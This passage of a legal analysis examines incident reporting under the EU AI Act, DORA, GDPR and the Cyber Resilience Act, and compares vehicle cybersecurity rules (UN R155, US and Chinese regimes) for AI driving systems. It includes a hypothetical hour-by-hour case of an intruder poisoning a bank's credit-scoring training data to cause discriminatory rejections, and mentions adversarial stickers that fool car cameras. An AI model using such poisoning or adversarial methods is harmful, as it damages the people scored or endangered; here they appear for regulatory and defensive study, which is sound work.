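### When Article 73(9) limits the AI Act report

If a provider of an Annex III system is already subject to an EU law with equivalent reporting duties, Article 73(9) requires it to report only breaches of obligations protecting fundamental rights. This is meant to avoid two reports on the same event while making sure that an authority still learns of harm to people's rights.

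Whether the limit in Article 73(9) applies depends on who provides the system. A bank that builds its own scoring model is a provider and already reports major incidents under DORA. It can argue that the limit applies, although Article 73(9) doesn't name DORA or define "equivalent". A software company that sells the same model to the bank normally doesn't have to report under DORA, so it has to consider the full list of serious incidents.

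The limit may save the bank little work. A scoring model is unlikely to kill anyone or damage property, but it can easily discriminate, and Article 73(9) still requires the bank to report discrimination. Article 73(10) sets a similar limit for medical devices, because manufacturers already report deaths and serious harm to health under the device regulations.

The recipient of the report can also vary. Under Article 74(6), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a bank's financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for AI systems directly connected with its financial services. But if a software company bases its scoring system on a general-purpose AI model it also developed, it instead reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

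### A poisoned credit model, hour by hour

Suppose a bank runs a credit-scoring model on its servers. A software company first sold the model in January 2028, and the company's retraining tool updates it every month from the bank's loan records.

At **09:00 on Monday 6 March 2028**, the bank's security team discovers that an intruder with a stolen password has copied 60,000 customer files. The bank is now aware of a personal data breach, so its GDPR deadline is 09:00 on Thursday. The latest time DORA allows for a first report is 09:00 on Tuesday.

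At 13:00 on Monday, the bank classifies the incident as major because an attacker broke into its systems and took data. The first DORA report is due by 17:00. The bank sends it at 16:00, so the next is due by 16:00 on Thursday. It doesn't need to send a separate NIS2 report unless national law requires one. The files contain incomes and debts, so the bank also starts drafting messages to customers.

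At 11:00 on Wednesday, an analyst compares the training data with an old backup and finds that the intruder altered 900 of 400,000 loan records in January. The bank stops using the model, sends applications to staff and tells the software company. Unauthorised alteration of personal data is also a breach under the GDPR, so the bank adds it to its notification. It also includes the discovery in its next DORA report.

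Under Article 73(6) of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The bank and the company might want to retrain the model immediately, but this could alter it in that way. The safest course is to preserve the poisoned model, its training data and its logs, and repair a copy.

**At 14:00 on Thursday**, the software company finds reliable evidence that the intruder exploited a flaw in its retraining tool, which accepted altered records without checking them. As the manufacturer, it must send a CRA warning by 14:00 on Friday and a fuller report by 14:00 on Sunday. If the intruder had used only the stolen password, there might have been no product vulnerability to report.

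**Friday, 15:00.** Analysts use a clean version of the model to rescore the applications that the bank has received since January. They find that the poisoned version wrongly rejected 140 people, most of them from one ethnic minority. This is strong evidence of unlawful discrimination and therefore of a serious incident under the AI Act. The company must report it by 25 March, counting from Friday. If an authority decided that the bank had been aware of the serious incident on Wednesday, the deadline would be 23 March, so the company should report by then.

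The copying of the files was easy to recognise as an incident, because the intruder moved a large amount of data out of the bank. The poisoning caused no outage and set off no alarm. It changed only 0.2% of the records, and the model still identified almost as many defaulters as before, so staff could easily have mistaken the difference for ordinary drift. Most of the deadlines depend on someone being aware of the incident, so an attack that nobody recognises may never be reported.

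Reporting duties are harder to apply when someone poisons the training data without breaking in. Suppose a broker submits hundreds of carefully chosen but genuine applications over a year, knowing that the bank will train on the results. The broker has copied nothing and altered no existing record, so there may be no personal data breach, and it is debatable whether the bank's computer systems have suffered a security incident under DORA. Yet the model may now treat the broker's future clients too generously. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a report only if the poisoning leads to one of the listed harms.

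### CRA reporting since September 2026

The CRA's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, 15 months before the law's main duties, and cover products that were already on the market. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the reporting duties also apply to open-source software stewards (organisations that support open-source projects) to the extent that they are involved in developing the products.

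The manufacturer submits each report once, and the platform sends it to ENISA and the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. A leaked report can be dangerous because it may describe a weakness that has no fix yet. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Commission regulation of December 2025 therefore specifies when the authorities may delay passing a report on.

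The platform opened on the day the duty began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported three days later that it was live. ENISA doesn't appear to have published figures since then on the number or quality of reports. The launch shows that a common channel is technically possible, but there is little public evidence of how well it works under pressure.

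### The proposed single reporting point

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU portal that ENISA would run for incident reports under several laws. The proposal is part of a separate Digital Omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity, which is not yet law. The Omnibus would also give controllers 96 hours to report a data breach under the GDPR, and require a report only when the risk to people is high.

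The portal would change how organisations send NIS2 reports, but the existing triggers, contents and deadlines would remain, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. A bank could report through one website and still have to work out which laws applied. Risk.net's *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* reports that financial firms had similar doubts about the portal.

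The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE supported the portal in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), but argued that "simplification cannot stop at the portal". It wanted the portal to also cover AI Act reports, with a common template and aligned deadlines. With a common template, the bank's staff would not have to describe the same intrusion four times. Aligned deadlines would be harder to design, because a supervisor may need to know about a failing payment system within hours, while evidence of discrimination can take weeks to collect.

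France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed an EU-level portal in March in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). In June, Pisonero Hernández reported in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that critics worried about the portal's complexity and the risks to national security. A database of recent attacks on Europe's banks, hospitals and power grids would be an attractive target. But each national portal would also need protection, and some countries may have fewer specialists to provide it.

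The Council, which represents the member states, removed the proposal from its agenda in late June after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. It agreed its position on 21 October. It wants an entry point in each country and an EU information point instead of one EU portal, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position also includes steps towards a harmonised framework for notifications, including across borders.

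A national entry point could be almost as convenient as an EU portal for a bank that operates in one country. A company with customers in 12 countries would benefit less, unless the national systems exchanged reports reliably. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position on the wider package. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions can start negotiating the final law only after that.

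## Which security rules govern self-driving vehicles in Europe?

Road vehicles have been in Section B of Annex I since the AI Act was adopted (the 2026 amendment later moved machinery there too), so the software that drives a car can be a high-risk AI system and still fall outside Article 15. Its security depends mainly on type approval, in which a national authority certifies a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. It depends in particular on R155, the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity.

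### High-risk, but outside Article 15

Suppose a robotaxi's AI system detects pedestrians, plans a path and applies the brakes. The system is a safety component because its failure could kill people. The vehicle also needs approval from an outside authority, so the system meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk.

Article 2(2) then exempts high-risk AI systems in Section B products from most of the AI Act's requirements. In the version the European Union adopted in July 2026, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to them. Article 6(1) classifies the systems as high-risk, Article 60a allows road tests, and the others are final provisions, most of which amend other laws. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for developing and testing new AI systems, also apply, but only if the sector's own law includes the high-risk requirements.

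If an attacker made a robotaxi run over and kill someone, an authority could not fine the manufacturer for breaching Article 15 of the AI Act, and the manufacturer would not have to report the death under Article 73.

Two of the AI Act's final provisions are meant to bring its high-risk requirements (Articles 8 to 15) into vehicle law. The European Commission's *Article 107* page shows an addition to Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on type approval, and its *Article 109* page shows a matching addition to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation. When the Commission adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components under either law, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account".

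This duty falls on the Commission, so a carmaker can't breach it. It is also weaker than the equivalent duty for machinery, because it has no deadline and covers only Articles 8 to 15. The Commission could presumably take Article 15 into account and then decide that vehicle law is already sufficient.

### Has the Commission taken Article 15 into account?

The Commission adopted one implementing act and one delegated act in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* changed the rules for fully automated vehicles, using the power that Article 109 refers to. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* added driver assistance and automated valet parking to the EU's list of type-approval requirements, using the power that Article 107 refers to. The recitals of both acts give reasons for the changes at some length but don't mention the AI Act.

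The Commission did not breach its duty, because Articles 107 and 109 began to apply only on 27 July 2026. But the acts that most recently expanded automated driving in EU law do not mention Article 15. According to Recital 27 of the July amendment, the Section B laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course".

The words "taken into account" seem to allow either a thorough or a minimal transfer. A thorough transfer would require manufacturers to test their driving models against poisoned data and adversarial examples and show the results to the approval authority. A minimal one might be a recital stating that R155 is sufficient.

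### Traffic lights, moods and add-on boxes

The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), the product route. Some AI in or around cars is high-risk under Annex III instead and will still have to meet Article 15.

Annex III includes safety components used to manage and operate road traffic. If a city buys an AI system that controls its traffic lights, the provider must protect the system against attackers who try to turn every light at a junction green.

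A robotaxi takes part in road traffic without managing it. One could argue that its driving software also operates road traffic, but that broader reading would leave Article 2(2) with little effect on vehicles. A robotaxi company's control centre is a harder case. It probably manages traffic if it closes lanes or sets speed limits for everyone, but probably not if it only chooses routes for the company's own 200 cars.

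Annex III also covers emotion recognition. If a system uses a cabin camera to infer that the driver is angry and then plays calmer music, its provider must meet Article 15 unless it can use the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. This applies even though the software that steers the same car is exempt. If the driver is an employee at work, the AI Act bans inferring their emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

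Detecting tiredness does not count as emotion recognition under the AI Act, because recital 18 excludes physical states such as fatigue. A drowsiness alarm that is part of the approved vehicle is a safety component, so it falls under vehicle law.

The AI Act does not clearly settle how it applies to a camera system that detects anger and slows the car down. The system is high-risk under Article 6(1) as a vehicle safety component, and under Annex III because it recognises emotions. Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts it because it is high-risk under Article 6(1). A provider could then avoid Article 15 by connecting an emotion recognition system to the brakes. The better reading is probably that the Annex III classification still applies. The 2026 amendment explains which assessment procedure to follow when a Section A product also falls within Annex III, but it has no such rule for Section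 B products.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) excludes products covered by Regulation 2019/2144. *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from the trade publication Automotive IQ, proposes a practical test for aftermarket devices. Under this test, a tracking box that is part of the type-approved vehicle stays outside the CRA, but the same box falls under it if a company sells it separately and a haulier fits it to a truck months later, however deeply it connects to the truck's network. The manufacturer of a separately sold box is therefore already subject to the CRA's reporting duties.

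This is a useful rule of thumb but not the exact legal test, since Regulation 2019/2144 also covers some components that have their own type approval. Even if the box falls under the CRA, Article 15 applies only if it is also a high-risk AI system, for example because another product law in Annex I requires a third-party assessment.

A single truck can have several security files: one for the base vehicle, one from the company that built its body, and one for the tracking box. An attacker who gets in through the box may be able to reach the brakes, so the truck's manufacturer can't ignore that risk. R155 lists devices plugged into a vehicle's diagnostic port as a threat.

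### What R155 requires of a manufacturer

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where countries agree on common vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cars, vans, buses, trucks, trailers and many two- and three-wheelers that have at least one electronic control unit. The General Safety Regulation made it mandatory in the EU for new types of cars, vans, buses and trucks from July 2022, and for every new vehicle in those categories from July 2024.

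A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and an approval for each vehicle type. The management system is the set of processes and responsibilities the manufacturer uses to deal with attacks. The certificate is valid for up to three years, and the authority can check the system at any time. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the manufacturer may lose the vehicle type approvals that depend on it.

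The management system must cover development, production and the period after production, until no vehicle of the type is in use. The manufacturer must have processes for finding and treating risks, testing vehicles, managing suppliers, and monitoring vehicles on the road for new attacks. It must also be able to supply data for investigating an attack.

The second approval is for the vehicle type. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the vehicle's critical elements, how they interact, and their connections with outside systems. It must then protect the vehicle with proportionate measures and test whether they work.

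The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures. It tests a sample of the measures, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high, but may look at others. This saves time, but if the manufacturer wrongly rates a risk as low, the authority is less likely to test the defence against it.

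Manufacturers can apply for approval in any country that uses R155, so they might look for the most lenient authority. To prevent this, each authority must share its assessment methods and minimum performance levels with the others before it grants its first approval. It must also upload every approval to a shared database within 14 days. Other authorities can object, and a UN working party can agree on a common interpretation.

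After approval, the manufacturer must deal with threats and vulnerabilities that need a response, and must do so "within a reasonable timeframe". R155 doesn't define this in days or months. More serious flaws need a faster response, but an authority and a manufacturer could easily disagree about whether six weeks is a reasonable time to fix a flaw that lets strangers disable the brakes.

The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work. It must report more often "if relevant", again without a fixed deadline. If its reports or its response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the management-system certificate.

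### The threat list in Annex 5

Annex 5 of R155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and matches them with mitigations. The threats concern servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes, external connections, stored data and code, and weaknesses in design. Examples include staff misusing their access and a thief copying encryption keys. The manufacturer must use a listed mitigation if it is relevant to a risk, and must find another if it isn't relevant or isn't enough.

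Some of the mitigations are specific, such as verifying that messages are authentic and unaltered. Others are very general, such as following best practices and testing with "adequate coverage" to address software bugs.

The annex mentions neither data poisoning nor adversarial examples. A few entries cover related threats, such as unauthorised software changes, compromised parts, and interference with sensors. The example for sensors is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor, which is quite different from a sticker that makes a camera system misread a sign.

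R155 still covers AI-specific attacks indirectly, because the manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk" as well as those in the annex. A robotaxi risk assessment that omitted adversarial examples would be hard to defend as exhaustive. But the omission of an unlisted threat is harder for an authority to spot, because the authority must already know about the threat and can't just check the assessment against the annex.

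### A risk assessment, step by step

R155 doesn't prescribe a method for the risk assessment. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. *Under Attack* (Vellinga and Mulder, 2025), a legal comparison of the rules for cars and smartphones, points out that the standard is not binding but that following it could be a sensible way to manage liability risk. A well-documented method may also help with approval, because an approval authority can refuse a vehicle it considers unsafe even if the vehicle meets every mandatory requirement.

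In this example, the robotaxi sometimes gets stuck behind a parked lorry. It stops and alerts a remote operator, who sends it a path around the lorry. All the scores and ratings below are illustrative.

The first step is to identify the asset, meaning something whose loss of security could cause harm. Here the asset is the integrity of the operator's message, because if an attacker altered the message, the car might drive into oncoming traffic.

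Next, the company describes a threat scenario in which an attacker sends a false path to a stopped car. It rates the impact separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. The attack could kill someone, so the safety impact is "severe", the highest of four levels. The privacy impact is "negligible".

The company then lists the ways an attacker could do this and estimates how feasible each one is. One approach gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires, so harder attacks get more points. In this example, a total below 14 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

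| What the attack requires | Forging messages on the mobile link | Stealing an operator's login | Stealing a login after new defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Inside knowledge | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 11 | 27 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Very low |

Attackers usually choose the easiest route, so the stolen login determines the risk rating. Severe impact and high feasibility give a risk of 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

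Finally, the company decides how to treat the risk. It could avoid the risk by removing remote guidance and sending a technician to every stuck car. It could share the risk, for example through insurance, though insurance would not protect a pedestrian. It could also accept the risk, which would be indefensible at level 5. The company chooses to reduce it by giving each operator a physical security key, which an attacker would have to steal along with the password. As the third column shows, the impact is still severe, but the feasibility is now very low, and the risk falls to 2.

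The company also programs the car to reject any path that its sensors show to be unsafe. This helps even if an attacker gets both the password and the key, or an operator turns hostile.

The numbers make the reasoning easy to check, but they are still judgements. If another analyst thought the original login attack needed more inside knowledge and gave it 7 points instead of 3, the total would rise to 15. That would lower the feasibility to medium and the risk to 4 for the same car.

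AI-specific attacks can be even harder to score. Designing a sticker that fools a camera system may take experts several months, but once the design is published, anyone with a printer can use it. The company would have to revise its score on the day of publication, which is one reason R155 requires manufacturers to keep their assessments current.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/SAE 21434 treats AI much like any other vehicle software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Like ISO/SAE 21434, it is not binding.

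It covers safety, and extends established methods for handling faults and performance limits to systems that learn from data. A manufacturer following it would define what the AI system must do and in which conditions, then set requirements for the training and test data. If the robotaxi will drive in snow, the manufacturer should be able to show that the data includes enough snowy streets. The manufacturer would then build an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the evidence shows the system is safe enough, and keep checking that argument after the cars are on the road.

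This work can also help with security, because a manufacturer that records where each training image came from has a better chance of finding poisoned ones. But good performance in snow is weak evidence that a model can resist attack. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore complements the risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434, and neither document replaces testing the model against deliberate attacks.

### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

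*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical requirements for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It deals mainly with how the vehicle drives, while R155 and the UN regulation on software updates, R156, still govern general cybersecurity.

Until March 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 self-driving vehicles of each type in the EU per year. The European Commission then lifted this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

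The amendment also contains a security rule for valet parking. A car may use markers or sensors in the garage, such as a camera that detects a child behind a pillar. If the system relies on outside information, the manufacturer alone must ensure its "availability, compatibility and security" while the car is driving itself, even if another company runs the garage.

If an attacker breaks into the garage's network and deletes the child from the data sent to the car, the manufacturer can't defend itself by blaming the garage's operator. It therefore has good reason to inspect garages before letting its cars use their data, and to make sure its cars can stop safely using their own sensors. The rule doesn't specify how secure the information must be or how the authority should test this.

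The rules for safety tests are more detailed. For example, the tester places a dummy behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The dummy represents the smallest pedestrian that the system can detect. The authority sets the criteria for passing and can add further scenarios. These tests show whether the car stops for the dummy, but not whether it would still stop if someone tried to hide the dummy from the system.

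### The new UN regulation is not yet in force

The UN vehicle forum approved worldwide rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the adopted text as number 185.

UN Regulation 185 can't enter into force before late January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft only on 28 July, and that countries then had six months to object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave an estimate of about a month, but the treaty notice is better evidence.

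According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the negotiations, Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests than on a "safety case" that explains with evidence why the vehicle is safe, the manufacturer's safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is on the road. R155 covers the same kinds of vehicle, so both regulations can apply at once.

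This flexible approach suits a technology that changes quickly. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK, the US and the international association of carmakers all welcomed the draft. China added that more work was necessary and that its national rules would be more detailed. The approach has the same weakness as Article 15, in that an authority has to judge whether an argument is convincing and may have little to compare it with. The forum was still writing a guidance document in March.

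The EU may also have to add the regulation to its own list of type-approval requirements, as it did in March 2026 for an earlier UN regulation on driver assistance. If the Commission does this by the same route, Article 107 will require it to take Articles 8 to 15 into account. That would be a good time to ask whether a safety case must cover attacks on the AI model.

### Do vehicle rules protect as well as the CRA?

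The EU's legislators excluded cars from the CRA because R155 already applied to them. Recital 14 of the proposal, as quoted by Vellinga and Mulder, allows such an exclusion only if sectoral rules achieve "the same level of protection". Vellinga and Mulder challenge the assumption that the rules for cars do so, and ask whether a smartphone could end up more secure than a car.

The CRA sets requirements for both the product and its maker's processes, while R155 concentrates on the processes that should lead to a secure vehicle. The table compares their main points.

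| | CRA | R155 |
|---|---|---|
| Security updates | Normally free, and separate from new functions where feasible | Response to serious enough vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe"; no rule on price |
| Duration | At least five years, unless the product's expected use is shorter | Until no vehicle of the type is in operation |
| Reports to authorities | Warning within 24 hours about an actively exploited vulnerability | At least once a year |
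| Information for the public | Details of fixed vulnerabilities; date when support ends | No duty to publish |
| Check by an outside body | Only for some products | For every vehicle type |

Security rules protect cars for longer than smartphones. A carmaker's duties continue even if only a few cars of a type are still on the road after 25 years, and it can't choose an earlier end date. A smartphone maker has to estimate how long people will use its phone, and Vellinga and Mulder suggest that it has an incentive to keep expectations close to the five-year minimum.

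Enforcing those duties so late may be difficult, though. An authority's main sanction under R155 is to withdraw an approval, which matters much less to a company that stopped making the model 15 years ago than to one that wants to sell more cars. Withdrawal also doesn't repair the cars that people already own.

Cars also get more independent checking than smartphones, since most smartphone makers can assess their own products. Vellinga and Mulder warn that this difference can matter when a driver connects a phone to the car's entertainment system, because an attacker might get from the phone to the steering. Many cars separate their networks to some extent, so Vellinga and Mulder's claim that vehicles do not isolate safety-critical systems from others is too sweeping. R155 lists bypassing this separation as a threat, but it doesn't explicitly require every car to have it.

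The CRA requires more public disclosure than R155. Phone makers must publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, which owners and researchers can learn from. Under R155, most of this information goes to the approval authority. Carmakers share warnings through an industry group, Auto-ISAC, but membership is voluntary and the warnings aren't shared with the public.

The CRA's wording on updates is clearer, but other laws reduce the difference. EU consumer law requires sellers to give private buyers the security updates that keep goods in line with the sales contract, whether those goods are phones or cars.

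Vellinga and Mulder conclude that the question "cannot be answered fully" because much depends on how manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. They propose that the EU work within the UN forum to keep the two systems from diverging and, if necessary, add its own requirements to the General Safety Regulation.

The European Commission says in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) that R155 achieves "at least the same level of protection" as the CRA and fits better with type approval. The point about type approval is persuasive, because a carmaker subject to both laws would need two assessments of the same electronics. The Commission mostly asserts the point about protection. It doesn't compare the requirements one by one, and its own explanatory memorandum refers only to "a similar level".

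That 2025 act extended the CRA exclusion to motorcycles and other light vehicles, except cycles designed to pedal. R155 becomes mandatory for new types of these vehicles on 11 December 2027, but for existing types only on 11 June 2029. This leaves an 18-month gap in which manufacturers can sell existing types of motorcycle that have to meet neither R155 nor the CRA.

Industry groups disagree on which law is better. When a UN working party discussed farm vehicles in 2023, the farm machinery association CEMA preferred the CRA, while the car suppliers' association CLEPA wanted R155 to cover motorcycles too, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Comparison between UN R155 and the EU Cyber-Resilience Act* (2023). Governments also disagreed. Germany considered the CRA the wrong instrument for tractors, the UK thought laws of this kind were not strict enough for them, and Italy saw no great difference in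 strictness.

Italy's view seems about right for ordinary attacks on a car's software, with the CRA stronger on speed and openness and R155 stronger on duration and outside checks. Vehicle law looks weaker when the target is an AI model, because the CRA route to Article 15 still requires evidence about AI-specific attacks and vehicle law has no equivalent condition. It won't have one unless the Commission writes it.

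### Testing on public roads

A manufacturer usually needs to test a robotaxi in real traffic before the vehicle can get type approval. Article 60a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in 2026, lets member states allow such tests for high-risk AI in Section B products. To do so, a member state must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the manufacturer and the authority must agree on a test plan.

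The tests are meant to check whether the system meets Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer can therefore measure its robotaxi against Article 15 during a test, even though it has no direct duty to meet that article when selling the vehicle.

Many of the AI Act's general conditions for real-world tests also apply under Article 60a. A test may last six months and be extended by another six, and qualified people must oversee it. The manufacturer must report serious incidents, and must suspend the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately. The manufacturer thus has a stricter duty under the AI Act to report incidents involving a test car than those involving the finished product.

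Two of the general conditions fit cars badly. The first is that the system's decisions must be reversible. Article 60a omits this condition, presumably because collisions can't be reversed. The second, which Article 60a keeps, is that participants must give informed consent, and testers can get this from passengers but not from pedestrians crossing the road. The AI Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test, so pedestrians probably don't count, although they bear much of the risk.

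The relationship between Article 60a and vehicle law is also unclear. Tests must comply with the sector's own testing rules, but those rules must not prevent Article 60a from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A manufacturer might argue that this wording overrides an inconvenient safety rule. The requirement for a high level of protection is a good reason to reject that argument, and a national framework could reject it explicitly.

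## What do other countries require?

R155 is a UN vehicle regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members can accept each other's type approvals. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to the agreement. The United States and China don't, so a carmaker can't rely on a European cybersecurity approval in either country. China has written its own mandatory standards, which resemble the UN rules. The US has no mandatory federal cybersecurity standard for vehicles and relies mostly on recalls, though it also bans some technology because of the supplier's links to China or Russia.

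### The United States: self-certification and recalls

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for things like brakes, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply, and no federal authority approves a vehicle before it goes on sale.

NHTSA offers only advice on cybersecurity. Its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) takes account of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard many carmakers use to comply with R155, but is "voluntary and non-binding".

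A carmaker that ignores the advice can still face a recall. In the 2016 edition of *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Modern Vehicles*, NHTSA took the view that its authority covers cybersecurity even without a specific standard. US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and a software flaw can be such a defect. In 2015, two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The recall depended on outsiders finding the flaw and making it public, though it didn't require a criminal to have used it.

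The government may not first check a vehicle until it enters commercial service, as happened with Tesla's Cybercab. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met all applicable standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day to examine the data behind that certification, including how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Because there is no security standard to certify against, even a valid certification would be little evidence of whether an attacker could take over a Cybercab.

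Since 2021, NHTSA has also used a standing order to collect reports of crashes involving automated driving. The order requires a report only after a crash, so an intruder could copy a company's driving model or find a way to unlock 500 of its cars without triggering a report.

States also require their own permits. California's 2018 rules on driverless cars made manufacturers certify that their vehicles could detect and respond to cyberattacks in line with industry best practice. This is another form of self-certification, but a state can act quickly when something goes wrong. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

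Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US federal government is working on rules for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road. An NHTSA plan published by the Office of Management and Budget calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Such tests are better suited to checking whether a car stops at a crossing than to checking its security, because attackers change their methods.

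### A rule about who made the software

In January 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the only binding federal rule aimed at connected-car security. The rule restricts technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. BIS's *Connected Vehicles* justifies the restriction on the grounds that those governments may compel the companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the United States.

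The rule covers the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, and the software that drives the car without human input. The software bans start with model year 2027 and the hardware bans with model year 2030. Importers and manufacturers must declare each year that they comply, according to BIS. Vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt, as are cars already on the road. BIS has also issued three general authorisations that narrow the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*.

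Carmakers with these links face a broader ban. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that they can't sell connected cars in the United States that contain the covered technology, wherever its parts come from. They also can't run commercial services with self-driving cars there. In July 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill to ban certain Chinese cars by statute (Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026)).

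Rules about a supplier's origin and rules about a product's security address different dangers. Suppose a carmaker can buy a modem from a company in Ohio or one in Shenzhen. The Ohio modem has a default password that anyone can look up, while the Shenzhen modem has passed every security test. The BIS rule allows the Ohio modem and bans the Shenzhen one, which is roughly the opposite of what R155 would do.

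The BIS rule nevertheless covers the risk of malicious future updates, which product testing can't. The Shenzhen company can send its modems updates with a valid digital signature. If its government ordered it to send a malicious one next year, no test today would find it, because the update doesn't exist yet. The company would also have legitimate access, so it might not count as the kind of "unauthorised third party" that Article 15 of the AI Act is meant to stop.

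Origin is also easier to check than security, since checking it mostly means reading ownership records and supply contracts. But a hostile government can break into a supplier it doesn't own, and the rule doesn't make the Ohio company any harder to break into.

### China: the same idea with set tests

China's standards on vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) are mandatory, so companies may not make, sell or import products that don't comply. Chinese authorities have also added GB 44495 to the country's compulsory product certification, according to IGARR's *China* (2025).

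SESEC's *New Mandatory Standards for Vehicle Cybersecurity* reported that both standards were due to apply from 1 January 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an amendment later that month limited them to passenger and goods vehicles, and applied them to new types submitted for approval from 1 July 2026. Its author compiled this guide with language models and warns that it isn't authoritative. A commercial listing for GB 44496 confirms that a 2026 amendment exists, but not what it changed.

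Like R155, GB 44495 requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system, including a process for collecting, analysing and fixing vulnerabilities. The two differ mainly in testing. What the authority tests under R155 depends largely on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, whereas the Chinese standard has its own chapters of technical requirements and of inspection and test methods, according to the contents list in Code of China's *GB 44495-2024* (2024).

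Prescribed tests make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid scrutiny by rating a risk as low, and they make results easier to compare. Manufacturers also know in advance what to prepare for. But a carmaker could pass every test and still be vulnerable to an attack that the standard's drafters hadn't thought of. It might identify that attack under R155, which requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk".

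China is also writing rules for the driving system itself. GB 44721, which applies from July 2027, will require a safety file and third-party testing for cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. In November 2026 a standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on the AI's information security and one on risk assessment. They won't be mandatory, but they cover AI, which R155's threat list leaves out.

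Checks continue after approval. In August 2026, four government agencies began a one-year campaign on vehicle quality, in which they are checking, among other things, whether cybersecurity and AI safety protections are adequate.

### The United Kingdom: the vehicle first, the control centre later

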